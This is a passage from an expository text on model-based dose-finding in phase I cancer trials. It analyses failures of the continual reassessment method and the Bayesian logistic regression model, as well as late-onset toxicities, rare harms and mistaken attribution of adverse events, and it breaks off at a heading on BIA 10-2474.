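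A single trial can't show whether its model is calibrated, because nobody learns the true DLT rates. Statisticians check calibration in simulations, where they set the true rates, and the result holds only for the kinds of drug they simulated.

### A recommendation to escalate after two DLTs in two patients

Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer published the best-known failure in 2008. Their trial had 15 doses from 1 to 250 mg and a target of 30%. It used the one-parameter continual reassessment method (CRM), which raises every skeleton value to the same power. Iasonos and Wages list the first 18 patients individually in *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods*, using only the ten lowest doses. The skeleton was almost flat and then steep, with values of 1% at 1 mg, 2.5% at 10 mg, 5% at 25 mg, 10% at 30 mg, 17% at 40 mg and 30% at 50 mg.

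The model therefore recommended 50 mg before anyone had taken the drug. The trial still started at 1 mg, under a rule that the dose could rise by no more than one level at a time.

| Patients so far | Latest dose | DLTs at that dose | Estimated DLT risk at 50 mg | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 30% | 50 mg |
| 3 | 1 mg | 0 of 3 | 15% | 50 mg |
| 7 | 2.5 mg | 0 of 4 | 9% | 50 mg |
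| 12 | 5 mg | 0 of 5 | 6% | 50 mg |
| 16 | 10 mg | 0 of 4 | 5% | 50 mg |
| 18 | 25 mg | 2 of 2 | 47% | 40 mg |

The model's estimated probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at 50 mg fell from 30% to 5%, although no patient had taken more than 10 mg. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, report that on the full list of doses the estimated maximum tolerated dose (MTD) had by then risen to 100 mg. The researchers agreed to skip two dose levels, going from 10 to 25 mg. Both patients who took 25 mg had DLTs, but the model then recommended 40 mg.

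The table makes it possible to recover the power behind that recommendation. The skeleton value at 50 mg is 0.30 and the estimate after 18 patients is 0.47, so

0.30^*a* = 0.47, which gives *a* = log 0.47 / log 0.30 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation for the 5% estimate after 16 patients gives a power of about 2.49. Applying each power to the rest of the skeleton produces the following curves.

| Dose | Skeleton | After 16 patients (*a* = 2.49) | After 18 patients (*a* = 0.63) |
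|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 25 mg | 5% | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 30 mg | 10% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 40 mg | 17% | 1% | 33% |
| 50 mg | 30% | 5% | 47% |

After 18 patients, the estimated risk at 40 mg was 3 percentage points from the target and the risk at 30 mg was 7 points away, so the model followed its rule correctly. But the curve estimated a 15% risk at 25 mg, which gives two DLTs in two patients a probability of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, even though the curve had been fitted to data that included those two patients.

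The model could not fit the risk at 25 mg more closely because it uses one power for all the doses. For the estimated risk at 25 mg to reach 50%, the power would have to fall to about 0.23. The curve would then show a 34% risk at 1 mg and 43% at 10 mg, yet none of the 16 patients at those low doses had a DLT. The fitted power is a compromise between the results from these patients and those from the last two. The error came from the shape of the curve. The prior on the power had little effect, since maximum likelihood, which uses no such prior, gives a power of about 0.61 and the same recommendation.

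An overdose limit would have ruled out 40 mg even with this curve. The estimate at that dose was 33%, so about half of the posterior distribution lay above 33%, and the standard BLRM limit allows no more than a quarter.

No patient received 40 mg. According to Oron and Hoff, the team paused the trial, replaced the one-parameter curve with a two-parameter one, and changed the decision rule to penalise toxicity more heavily. The new design recommended 20 mg. Three cohorts took that dose, two of the nine patients had DLTs, and 20 mg became the MTD. When Oron and Hoff ran the original model on the final data, it still recommended 30 mg.

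### Coherence

The failure at 25 mg is an example of what Cheung, a statistician who works on these designs, calls incoherence. A design is coherent if it never recommends a higher dose immediately after a patient has a DLT, or a lower dose immediately after a patient does not. Cheung proved that the one-parameter CRM is always coherent, provided patients receive the dose the model recommends.

This trial didn't meet the proviso. The two patients took 25 mg, far below the dose the model alone would have selected. Their DLTs lowered the estimated MTD from 100 to 40 mg, which was still above the dose they had taken. Any trial that starts well below the dose the model would select is open to the same problem until the dose given matches that dose. In an earlier version of their paper, Oron and Hoff argue that this is probably unavoidable as long as caution requires a low start and the scientific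 evidence points to a high MTD. They also note that tutorials promoting these designs did not clearly warn of it.

### A bad skeleton or too rigid a model

Statisticians disagree about what to learn from the trial. Iasonos and O'Quigley, who included it in a 2014 review, blame the skeleton, which placed the likely MTD at the tenth dose and assigned very low risks to the doses below it. They replaced it with a skeleton that assigns a risk of 30% to 1 mg, 40% to 2.5 mg and so on up to 99% at 50 mg, so that the model would recommend starting at the trial's actual starting dose. In their view, a sensibly tuned CRM needs no ad hoc rules to correct its recommendations.

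Their rerun of the trial with this skeleton, which Iasonos and Wages reproduce, treats one patient at a time and never escalates after a DLT. The first patients take 1, 5, 15, 20 and 25 mg. By the end, all four patients who took 25 mg have had a DLT and nobody at a lower dose has, including the ten who took 20 mg, but the model recommends 25 mg.

This counts against the claim that the skeleton was the only problem. The best-fitting power puts the risk at about 19% for 20 mg and 32% for 25 mg, because a one-parameter curve cannot rise from 0% to 100% between neighbouring doses. The skeleton is also hard to interpret as anyone's belief, since nobody thought that 1 mg had a 30% risk of a severe side effect. Oron and Hoff object that tuning priors this way to get good early behaviour goes against the rationale of Bayesian modelling, in which the prior is supposed to express what people know.

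Neuenschwander and colleagues blamed the single parameter. Their replacement was the model that became the BLRM, with 250 mg as its reference dose:

log-odds of a DLT = α + exp(β) × log(dose / 250 mg)

The second parameter, β, lets the curve stay near zero at 10 mg and climb quickly afterwards.

But the team changed the decision rule at the same time. *A207 NBG*, a reanalysis in the documentation of the dose-finding software package escalation, suggests that this change affected the recommended dose. With the two-parameter model and the ordinary rule of choosing the dose closest to the target, the recommendation after the two DLTs is to stay at 25 mg. It drops to 20 mg only with a rule that counts overdoses as worse than underdoses. The reanalysis is approximate because it treats the two parameters as independent in the prior and lists four patients at 5 mg when there were five.

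The new model also began from a less optimistic curve. With both parameters at their prior means in the reanalysis, the DLT risk at 25 mg is about 15%, three times the skeleton's figure. Because the curve, the starting beliefs and the decision rule all changed together, the trial cannot show which change solved the problem. The skeleton explains why the original model recommended a higher dose after two DLTs. It explains less well why that model still recommended 30 mg after 27 patients, and Neuenschwander and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point.

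### How two-parameter models get stuck

Defenders of the one-parameter CRM reply that a flexible curve has its own failure, which Cheung calls rigidity. A rigid design can reach a dose and then never leave it, whatever happens to the patients at that dose.

Iasonos and Wages illustrate this with NeuSTART, a dose-escalation trial of lovastatin. Its patients had had strokes, so it is only indirect evidence about cancer trials. The trial had five doses and a target DLT rate of 10%. None of three patients at dose 1 had a DLT, but one of three at dose 2 did. Cheung proved that, from then on, a two-parameter model would always recommend dose 1.

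This happens because a two-parameter curve fitted by maximum likelihood can match the observed DLT rates at both doses exactly, at 0% for dose 1 and 33% for dose 2. Dose 1 is 10 percentage points from the target and dose 2 is 23 points away, so the next patient takes dose 1. If that patient has no DLT, neither estimate changes, and the trial stays at dose 1 however many more patients tolerate it. With a one-parameter curve, each patient who tolerates dose 1 also lowers the estimate for dose 2, so the trial would eventually move up. The same link between doses caused the model's error in the Neuenschwander trial.

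A chance DLT in one patient at dose 2 could thus keep everyone on a dose that is too weak to help. Patients would be safe from DLTs, and the model would look cautious and safe to the committee.

A prior can help a stuck design escalate by ruling out extremely steep curves, but it can also cause a design to get stuck. crmPack's *trial sanity checks*, a guide to another software package, describes a two-parameter Bayesian design that gets stuck twice. First it cannot leave 25 mg, because the protocol allows rises of at most 33% at that level and the next dose is 40 mg. When the designers relax that rule, the design stops at 50 mg. After 13 patients without a DLT, the model still gives an 80% probability that 80 mg is an overdose, and the limit is 25%. With a weaker prior, the design can go on to 100 mg. Checking the arithmetic in the protocol is enough to find the first fault, but finding the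 second requires working out the model's recommendations in advance.

Iasonos, Wages and colleagues (2016), in *Dimension of Model Parameter Space and Operating Characteristics in Adaptive Dose-Finding Studies*, describe a school of thought that favors models with as few parameters as possible, usually one. Some good evidence supports this view. According to *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, Paoletti and Kramar generated 5,000 dose-toxicity curves and found that the one-parameter power model outperformed the two-parameter logistic model. Iasonos and Wages add that the two-parameter model does worse even when the simulated patients come from a two-parameter curve.

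Iasonos and Wages also cite a theorem showing that the estimates of the model's two parameters never settle on their true values, however many patients enter the trial. This happens because a trial stops collecting the information needed to estimate a slope as it concentrates its patients on one dose. They say the model might find the MTD anyway, though nobody has shown that it does. I would give the theorem little weight for trials of 25 patients because it concerns infinitely many, and the simulations are the stronger argument.

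Practice has gone the other way. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* describes the two-parameter BLRM as the predominant method in the recent literature. The overdose limit that comes with it is presumably part of the appeal. But *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, which introduced the overdose-averse rule in the reanalysis above, warns that escalation with overdose control can systematically underestimate the MTD.

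### A shallow skeleton and large cohorts

The Neuenschwander team stopped before the model's error reached a patient, but a model's error did reach patients in a trial of imatinib and docetaxel for prostate cancer, published in 2004. The trial had six dose levels from 20 to 45 mg/m² a week, a target toxicity rate of 30% and cohorts of six. The skeleton, the set of toxicity rates assumed before the trial, ran from 7% to 53%, with 30% at the third level, where the trial began.

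None of the first six patients had a DLT, and the next cohort went directly to the sixth level. Three of the first four patients there had DLTs, and the investigators stopped the cohort early. They moved down to the fourth level, where five of six patients had DLTs, and then back to the third, where three of six did. The third level became the MTD. In all, 11 of the 22 patients in the trial had DLTs, including 8 of the 10 treated above the MTD.

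The design allowed the jump because the protocol had no rule against skipping levels and the skeleton was shallow at the top. Its last three levels were 40%, 46% and 53%, so a small change in the power moves the recommendation a long way. A power of 1.75 is enough to lower the sixth level from 53% to 33%, making it the closest to the target. Yet six patients in a row without a DLT is unremarkable. It would have happened 12% of the time if the skeleton had been exactly right and the risk at the third level had been 30%.

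Large cohorts worsened the problem, because the model received no new data until several patients had taken the dose. Iasonos and Wages attribute the difficulties in the 2014 review's three problem trials to cohort size, the choice of prior, and the period over which doctors watch for DLTs.

Oron and Hoff compare this trial with another from the same hospital and year, which tested doxorubicin with radiotherapy in sarcoma. The sarcoma trial had the same 30% target and type of model, but a steeper skeleton and a rule against skipping levels. It reached the third of its four doses by the second full cohort and stayed there, with DLTs in 7 of 23 patients, which matched the target. The drugs differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the design, but a rule against skipping levels would have prevented the first trial's jump to the sixth level.

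Oron and Hoff recalculated the model's estimates for the prostate trial and found that it should have recommended the second level for the last cohort and as the final MTD. After all 22 patients, its estimated DLT rates were 28% for the second level and 43% for the third. No patient received the second level. Somebody had evidently chosen the third instead, and the trial's statistician could not recall why when Oron and Hoff asked him. The choice is defensible, since only 3 of the 12 patients at the third level (25%) had DLTs, and the model's estimate was higher because of the high rate of DLTs at the doses above. Without a record of the reasons, nobody can tell whether this was a considered override or a mistake.

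### Six skeletons on the same patients

People noticed the cases so far because they went wrong. *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) is less selective. It replays the results of a real trial of AZD3514, a prostate cancer drug, through the CRM with six different skeletons.

No patient below the top dose had met the trial's original definition of a DLT, but nausea and vomiting had made the higher doses intolerable. The team therefore counted moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as a DLT. Under that definition, none of the six patients at 250 mg once a day had a DLT, nor did any of the six at 500 mg once a day. One of six had a DLT at 1,000 mg once a day, three of six at 1,000 mg twice a day, and all four at 2,000 mg twice a day. With a 33% limit on the DLT rate, the MTD was 1,000 mg once a day.

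All six skeletons led to that dose, using 10 to 15 patients, compared with 18 for the 3+3 rule. This is reassuring about the final dose, but the skeletons differed in how many patients took the too-toxic dose of 1,000 mg twice a day. No patients took it with one skeleton, two did with another, and five did with each of the other four. One of those four was modelled on O'Quigley's original, and adding 10 percentage points to each of its values cut the number from five to zero. Clinicians drawing up a skeleton for a new drug are unlikely to know its risks to within 10 points.

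The four less cautious skeletons assigned a fifth patient to 1,000 mg twice a day after two of the first four had DLTs. James and colleagues think investigators might have wanted to override this. They think investigators might also have overridden the most cautious skeleton, but to raise the dose, because it selected the MTD without any patient having received the next dose.

Neither recommendation was incoherent. An investigator who refused the dose for the fifth patient would have been right in this trial, where three of six patients eventually had DLTs, but no one could have known that from the first four patients alone. If the true DLT risk at a dose is exactly one in three, two or more of the first four patients will have DLTs about 41% of the time.

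The study is limited to one drug, whose toxicity rose sharply around the MTD, which makes the right dose easier to find. The "true" MTD is also based on only six patients per dose.

### The order in which patients respond

Even with a reasonable skeleton, the recommendations depend heavily on which patients happen to enter first. Oron and Hoff simulated trials of 32 patients in cohorts of two, with six doses and a target toxicity rate of 30%. In one scenario where the true curve closely matched the model, the CRM usually did very well, most often giving the true MTD to 11 of the 15 cohorts after the first. But in 14% of the simulated trials, it gave that dose to two or fewer of those cohorts.

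In another scenario, the trial started at the true MTD. In about a fifth of the runs, the CRM immediately recommended a different dose and never recommended the MTD again.

To find the cause, Oron and Hoff kept the same 32 simulated patients, each with a fixed tolerance for the drug, and shuffled only the order in which they entered. The results varied almost as much as before. A trial with a typical group of patients could therefore spend most of its time at the wrong dose just because two sensitive patients entered early. Order mattered just as much in an interval design, which has no curve or prior.

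Early patients have this influence because their outcomes affect every later recommendation, and because the model assigns each cohort to whichever dose looks slightly better and so collects little information about the alternatives. In a trial outside cancer that Oron and Hoff describe, the target DLT rate was 10% and the first patient had a DLT at the third dose. The model then recommended the lowest dose and kept recommending it while ten patients in a row had no DLT. It would have needed 14 such patients before recommending a higher dose.

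In the simulations, CRM trials that settled on a dose early were no more likely than others to have settled on the true MTD. Roughly half of the trials had assigned the same dose five times in a row by the eighth cohort, and 80% to 90% had done so by the twelfth. A stable recommendation is mostly a feature of the method, but committees may find it reassuring, and some trials use it as a reason to stop.

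The prior has a similar hidden effect. Oron and Hoff kept the skeleton unchanged and tried three priors on the power. When the highest dose was the true MTD, the CRM selected it in 41% of the simulated trials with one prior, 29% with another and 7% with a third that strongly favored lower doses.

Oron and Hoff use these results to recommend up-and-down designs, in which the next dose depends only on the latest cohort. These designs spread patients across doses more predictably but found the MTD about as often as the CRM did, so whether to switch depends on how much one minds an occasional very bad trial. Iasonos and Wages cite a later comparison in which the CRM outperformed several interval designs.

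### What a reviewer can see in the data

Clinicians can spot an incoherent escalation without statistics, because the proposed dose is higher even though the last patients had dose-limiting toxicities. Some protocols forbid such escalations.

The Neuenschwander trial had an earlier warning that was just as clear. From the first patient on, the model recommended 50 mg while the trial was giving 1 mg. Because the one-level rule automatically reduced each recommendation, nobody had to reject one and ask what was wrong with the model. A committee that sees only the dose after the safety rules are applied misses this warning, so its report should also include the dose the model recommended before those rules.

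A reviewer can also compare the number of DLTs at each dose with the number expected from the fitted curve. Two DLTs at 25 mg, where 0.3 were expected, would have stood out. This comparison is crude, however, because at a dose whose true risk is 25%, two or more patients in a cohort of three will have DLTs 16% of the time. A committee that distrusted the model every time this happened would often be reacting to chance.

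Rigidity is much harder to see during a trial, because staying at a low dose looks like prudence. It shows up in dose transition pathways if statisticians continue them long enough after an early DLT, and three cohorts may be too few.

Moderate miscalibration is hard to detect at phase I sample sizes. If a model estimates a 25% risk of a DLT at some dose and the true risk is 40%, there is a 23% chance of seeing at most one DLT in six patients, which would seem to confirm the model's estimate. A conventional statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 56 patients at that dose, but most phase I trials treat between 10 and 40 in total. The Neuenschwander trial ended with two DLTs in nine patients at its MTD, and the data from those nine patients alone are compatible with a true risk anywhere from 3% to 60%.

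The committee also cannot tell whether its early patients were unusual, because it sees them in only one order. Iasonos and Wages report simulations that compared the CRM with an ideal method that knows how each simulated patient would respond to every dose. With 20 to 30 patients, the CRM's average accuracy score was 0.595 and the ideal method's was 0.655, where 1 means always finding the MTD. Most of the CRM's shortfall from a perfect score came from having so few patients, and a reviewer who sees only those patients cannot correct for it.

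## Unexpected side effects that the model does not record

Even a perfectly calibrated model estimates only the risk of events that the trial counts as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). A side effect can go uncounted because the definition leaves it out, it appears after the observation window closes, it is too rare to occur in a small trial, or someone attributes it to the wrong cause. Clinicians often know about harms that the definition leaves out or that appear late. They have little more information than the model does about harms that haven't happened yet, and they are usually the ones who attribute a side effect to the wrong cause.

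### Harms outside the DLT definition

Lung cancer patients who have chemotherapy and radiotherapy together often develop severe (grade 3) difficulty swallowing (dysphagia). It is so common that protocols usually don't count it as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical trial in which every patient at one dose level develops it. With no DLTs recorded, the model could recommend a higher dose, while the clinicians might reasonably conclude that the current dose was already above the maximum tolerated dose.

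The strength of that evidence depends on how many patients would have had the problem anyway. If standard treatment causes grade 3 dysphagia in 30% of patients, three patients out of three would have it by chance about 3% of the time. If the usual rate were 60%, this would happen 22% of the time and mean very little. A radiation oncologist probably knows the usual rate, but a model that uses only DLTs doesn't include it.

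van Werkhoven and colleagues would like teams to set a maximum acceptable rate for such events in advance. They accept that nobody can foresee every situation, so they want clinical review to guide every final decision to escalate.

How long a side effect lasts matters as well as how often it occurs. *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* gives grade 2 diarrhoea and dry mouth as examples of side effects that can become intolerable if they last long enough. A clinician who sees the same patient every week, or reads the patient's own reports, can notice when a side effect persists.

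### The gemcitabine transplant trial

In one study, clinicians' worries about milder side effects led them to change the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). *Bayesian Models and Decision Algorithms for Complex Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Thall, 2010) describes two parallel trials that added gemcitabine to two drugs that prepare patients for a stem cell transplant. One trial was for patients receiving a donor's cells and the other for patients receiving their own. Each used the continual reassessment method (CRM) to choose among ten doses, from 225 to 3,675 mg/m², with a target DLT probability of 10%. Only life-threatening or fatal damage to a vital organ within 30 days of the transplant counted as a DLT, and the definition excluded events that are routine after a transplant.

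None of the first 24 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity. The lead investigator then spread the same total dose over three days instead of two, and the first few patients on the new schedule had severe skin damage. The team suspended enrolment, returned to the two-day schedule and added more dose levels to the trial.

After 28 patients had received donor cells, the physicians became concerned about grade 3 skin damage and mucositis (inflammation of the mouth and gut lining) at the higher doses. The protocol had not counted these events as DLTs if treatment could resolve them within two weeks. The physicians now counted them and raised the target DLT rate from 10% to 15%. The higher target alone would have raised the recommended dose, but the recommendation fell sharply because so many patients at the higher doses now counted as having had a DLT.

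The physicians had information that the model lacked. Changing the definition was a better way to use it than repeatedly refusing recommendations, because the new definition corrected the estimates for every dose, while an override would have changed only one cohort's dose. But clinicians also caused harm in this trial when the lead investigator chose the three-day schedule, which the model had not recommended.

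Changing both the definition and the target also makes the final dose harder to interpret, and the AGILE trial's statisticians advise against changing the target after results are available. By Thall's count, the team designed this trial five times, and each change needed an ethics board's approval.

### Adding milder events to the model

Some designs give the model some of the information that clinicians see. In *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials*, Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher (2024) add a parameter to the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) to account for side effects that clinicians flag because they fall short of a DLT but suggest that a higher dose would cause one. The model raises its estimates of DLT risk as more patients have these side effects. In simulations, this version chose a toxic dose as the MTD significantly less often than the comparison designs and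 was about as good at finding the right dose.

*Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) uses milder side effects to control the size of the next change in dose. If a patient's worst side effect is grade 2, the dose rises by less than it would after a grade 1 side effect.

Other designs set separate targets for moderate and severe toxicity, or combine all of a patient's side effects into one score. Nizzardo and colleagues object that clinicians find it hard to relate such a score to the original grades.

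At least one completed trial has combined different kinds of toxicity. *Phase 1 adaptive dose finding study of neoadjuvant gemcitabine* reports on 36 patients with soft tissue sarcoma who received gemcitabine and radiotherapy before surgery. The design selected 700 mg/m² as the MTD. Four patients (24%) at that dose had grade 4 toxicity, and nobody in the trial died of side effects. Because the trial had no comparison, we can't tell whether a model using only DLTs would have selected a different dose.

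A design that fixes the weight of each side effect in advance helps mainly with the side effects its authors expected. The Nizzardo model is more flexible because clinicians flag events as the trial goes on. With either approach, the committee reviewing the recommended dose needs to know which events the model has used, or it may count them twice. For example, if the model has already raised its estimates because several patients were vomiting, a committee that then lowers the dose for the same reason has counted the vomiting again.

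### Harms that appear late

Most phase I trials count DLTs only in the first treatment cycle, which usually lasts three or four weeks. *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials of molecularly targeted and cytotoxic agents* covers 127 patients over 420 cycles. Seventeen of their side effects were classed as DLTs, seven of them in cycles 2 to 6. Even the approved dose of bortezomib, a blood cancer drug, has a DLT rate over a full course of treatment that is above the 20% to 33% trials conventionally accept.

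The treating clinicians see side effects that appear after the observation window closes, and a committee can take them into account even if the model doesn't include them. A longer window would include them in the model's data, but investigators in an ordinary CRM trial must follow each cohort to the end of the window before they can choose the next dose. In radiotherapy, where side effects can take six months or longer to appear, the trial would spend most of its time waiting.

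The time-to-event CRM, which Cheung and Chappell published in 2000, lets new patients enter while earlier ones are still under observation. A patient who has a DLT counts fully at once. A patient who has had none so far counts in proportion to the share of the window completed:

weight *w* = time observed / length of the window

In the ordinary CRM, a patient without a DLT contributes 1 − *p* to the likelihood, where *p* is the estimated DLT probability at that patient's dose. Here the contribution is 1 − *w* × *p*, where *w* is a weight. After 6 weeks of a 24-week window, *w* is 0.25, so the calculation in effect treats a quarter of the patient's DLT risk as past.

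The weighting can change the recommendation in the invented trial from the first section. In that trial, three patients took dose 1 without a DLT, one of three patients at dose 2 had a DLT, and three more then took dose 2. Suppose the window is 24 weeks, the first six patients have completed it, and the last three have had no DLT so far.

| Weeks completed by the last three | Weight | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Recommendation |
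|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8% | 22% | 37% | Dose 2 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 7% | 20% | 34% | Dose 2 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6% | 17% | 32% | Dose 3 |
| 24 | 1 | 4% | 14% | 27% | Dose 3 |

The recommendation rises to dose 3 after about 11 weeks, with more than half of the window left. This is reasonable if a DLT is equally likely in every week. But if most DLTs occur in the last few weeks, the three patients have faced very little of the risk by then, and the model gives their follow-up too much weight. A radiation oncologist who knows that a certain kind of lung damage takes months to develop would have good reason to wait, even though the patients' records show no sign of harm yet.

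Teams can build this kind of knowledge into the weights. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial of olaparib with radiotherapy that had a one-year window. The investigators expected about as many DLTs in the first three months as in the following nine, so they gave half the weight to each period. A patient with no DLT after six months therefore had a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5. According to *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy*, the investigators had started with the 3+3 rule and switched methods so that they could count late side effects.

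Patients who stop treatment early raise a similar problem, because they may have avoided a DLT only by taking less of the drug. In the olaparib trial, if a patient took less than 80% of the planned dose and had no DLT, their statistical weight in the analysis stopped increasing after their last day of full treatment. CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer, has no fixed rule for such patients. Its management group considers how much treatment each patient received and can ask the independent monitoring board for advice.

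### Fast enrolment and the cisplatin trial

When patients enrol continuously, a new patient may need a dose before earlier patients' results are complete. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* gives the example of a trial with a 28-day observation window and one new patient a week. When the fifth patient enters, the results of three earlier patients may still be pending. Thall describes a more extreme case, with a three-month window and six new patients a month, in which about 18 patients would enter before the first had completed the window. He calls any rule that relies on completed results "virtually useless" in that setting.

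A pancreatic cancer trial published in 2004 used the time-to-event CRM to find how much cisplatin doctors could add to full-dose gemcitabine and radiotherapy. It treated 19 patients with 30, 40 or 50 mg/m² of cisplatin. Nobody had a DLT at the two lower doses, but four of the eight patients at 50 mg/m² did, and 40 mg/m² became the MTD. The investigators were pleased with how quickly the trial finished and confident in the result, but they acknowledged that the design had put more patients above the MTD than a typical phase I design would.

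Iasonos and Wages cite this trial as an example of what can go wrong when patients enter quickly and the window is long. The investigators described the DLTs as acute, so the pace of enrolment may have mattered more than any delay in the side effects. Under the 3+3 rule, no more than six patients would have taken 50 mg. Waiting for the first three patients' results would have helped, but might not have been enough to show that the dose was too toxic. If the true risk were 50%, a group of three patients would have at least one DLT 88% of the time, but two or more only half the time.

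Simulation studies differ on how serious the problem is. In the 60,000 simulated trials in *Designing dose-escalation trials with late-onset toxicities*, the time-to-event CRM found the MTD more accurately than the standard design and treated more patients at or above it, but without significant extra risk. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (2011) finds that the method escalates too aggressively when patients enter quickly and DLTs come late, exposing a considerable number of patients to toxic doses. The results probably differ because of how fast the simulated patients entered and how late their DLTs occurred. Adding a rule that suspends enrolment made the method much safer in the 2011 simulations, with little loss of accuracy.

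A team can check whether waiting is worthwhile by running the model twice, once as if every pending patient will have a DLT and once as if none will. If the recommendation is the same both times, waiting cannot change the next dose. In the invented trial above, the model would recommend dose 1 if there were three DLTs among the pending patients and dose 3 if there were none, so the team has a good reason to wait.

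Some protocols make the pause automatic. For example, *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* gives rules for a version of the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) that handles late side effects, using a target dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of 20%. If three patients have taken a dose and none has had a DLT so far, the trial can escalate if one result is pending but must suspend enrolment if two or three are.

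*Magnetic resonance guided adaptive stereotactic body radiotherapy for lung tumors* describes a trial with a 12-month observation window. Before each new recommendation, the three patients in the current cohort must have been observed for at least three months each and at least 18 months in total. The first cohort must complete all 12 months before any dose escalation. Enrolment can continue in the meantime, because up to six further patients can receive the dose below the current recommendation.

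Investigators can also decide for themselves to wait. Van Werkhoven and colleagues report that they decline a recommended escalation more often with the time-to-event CRM than with the ordinary CRM, because of the time element. If many patients at one dose have had DLTs, clinicians may lower the dose for others still taking it. The statisticians must then decide how to count those patients.

### Harms too rare for the trial

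Reviewers cannot react to a side effect that no patient has had. If a drug causes a particular harm in 5% of patients, the probability of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 14% for a cohort of three and 72% for 25 patients, the typical number assessed for DLTs in the 53 model-based trials that Iasonos and Wages summarise.

| True rate of the harm | 3 patients | 10 patients | 25 patients | 100 patients |
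|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 93% | over 99% |

The figures for 25 patients overstate the chance of seeing a harm, because those patients are spread over several doses. In the 53 trials, 39% of patients took the dose that became the MTD, which would be about ten patients out of 25. A harm that affects 5% of patients has a 40% chance of appearing at least once among ten patients. A trial would need 59 patients at the same dose for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

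Before the first case of an unexpected side effect, clinicians may already know that a similar drug damaged the heart, or notice that liver enzymes are rising in several patients who still feel well. They then know what to watch for, but not how often it will happen.

Once a case occurs, clinicians' judgement matters a great deal. Suppose a dose kills 5% of patients and causes no other DLTs. If the target DLT rate is 25%, a standard model would recommend a higher dose, because 5% is below the target. A committee might stop the trial after one death, even though the DLT count alone would not justify stopping.

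### Side effects blamed on the wrong cause

Before a side effect can count as a DLT, someone usually has to decide whether the drug caused it. This can be hard to tell in people with advanced cancer, because the disease itself often causes exhaustion, pain or shortness of breath. Iasonos and O'Quigley (2016) call the decision subjective in *Phase I Designs that Allow for Uncertainty in the Attribution of Adverse Events* and warn that it can bias the estimated MTD.

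Placebo trials offer a way to check these decisions, because a placebo contains no active drug that could cause side effects. Hillman and colleagues (2010) examined 7,736 side effects among 398 patients in the placebo arms of two large cancer trials. Doctors had reported 47% of the events in one trial and 50% in the other as related to the study drug. When a patient had the same side effect at several visits, the attribution changed at least once in 36% of cases in one trial and 31% in the other.

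About half of the events were wrongly attributed, but the doctors' answers were often sensible. Doctors in placebo-controlled trials normally don't know which patients are taking the drug, and "related" included events they considered only possibly related. The changes between visits are harder to explain, although new information may account for some of them. Both results are only indirect evidence about phase I trials, where nearly every patient takes the drug and the events that matter most are severe.

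Some of the events in placebo arms may also be nocebo effects, symptoms that patients develop because they expect side effects. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients*, which covers many conditions besides cancer, finds that almost half of patients on placebo have side effects attributed to the drug. Comparisons with untreated groups suggested that the natural course of the disease and mistaken attribution were unlikely to explain this. Nocebo effects are a more plausible explanation for nausea or fatigue than for the organ damage that often counts as a dose-limiting toxicity.

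In a small trial, a single attribution can change the recommended dose, and the model can't detect a wrong one. In the invented trial, one DLT among the next three patients at dose 2 keeps the recommendation at dose 2. If a doctor wrongly blames that DLT on the cancer, the model recommends dose 3. If a doctor instead blames the drug for a second event that the cancer caused, the recommendation drops to dose 1.

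Iasonos, Gounder and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of non-drug-related toxicities on the estimation of the maximum tolerated dose*, simulated both kinds of error. Without errors, the CRM was on average 35% more accurate than the 3+3 rule. When 15% of the events with other causes were wrongly counted as DLTs, the CRM recommended a dose within two levels of the true MTD 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the 3+3 rule. The CRM performed better because it uses every patient's result. But two levels is a wide margin in a trial that may have only five or six doses, and the CRM's recommendation fell outside it about a third of the time.

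The 3+3 rule became more accurate when doctors made the opposite error and blamed other causes for 30% of the real DLTs. This is probably because the rule tends to stop too early, and missing some DLTs offsets that.

In trials that combine drugs, clinicians must also judge *which* drug caused the harm. *Design of a Phase I Drug Combination Study with Adaptive Allocation* describes Embolden, a lymphoma trial in which attributing a DLT to one of the drugs helps determine the next combination. This uses clinical knowledge well when one drug has characteristic side effects. If the attribution is wrong, though, the trial may reduce the dose of the harmless drug and continue with the dangerous one. Timing sometimes helps, since the second drug cannot have caused a side effect that appeared before it was given.

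The treating clinician has far more information about each case than the model does, but a committee that sees only "related" or "unrelated" cannot correct a mistake. *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* (2019) recommends recording more about patients' health when they enter a trial and sharing information about side effects faster. It also suggests replacing the five levels of attribution with two or three.

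Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues, in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials*, point out that there is no gold standard for judging whether an event has been attributed to the right cause, so they use the dose as a check. If events judged unrelated to the drug become more common as the dose rises, the drug may be causing some of them. A committee could make the same comparison from a table of all side effects by dose, although only a strong pattern would show up in a trial of 25 patients.

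### BIA 10-2474

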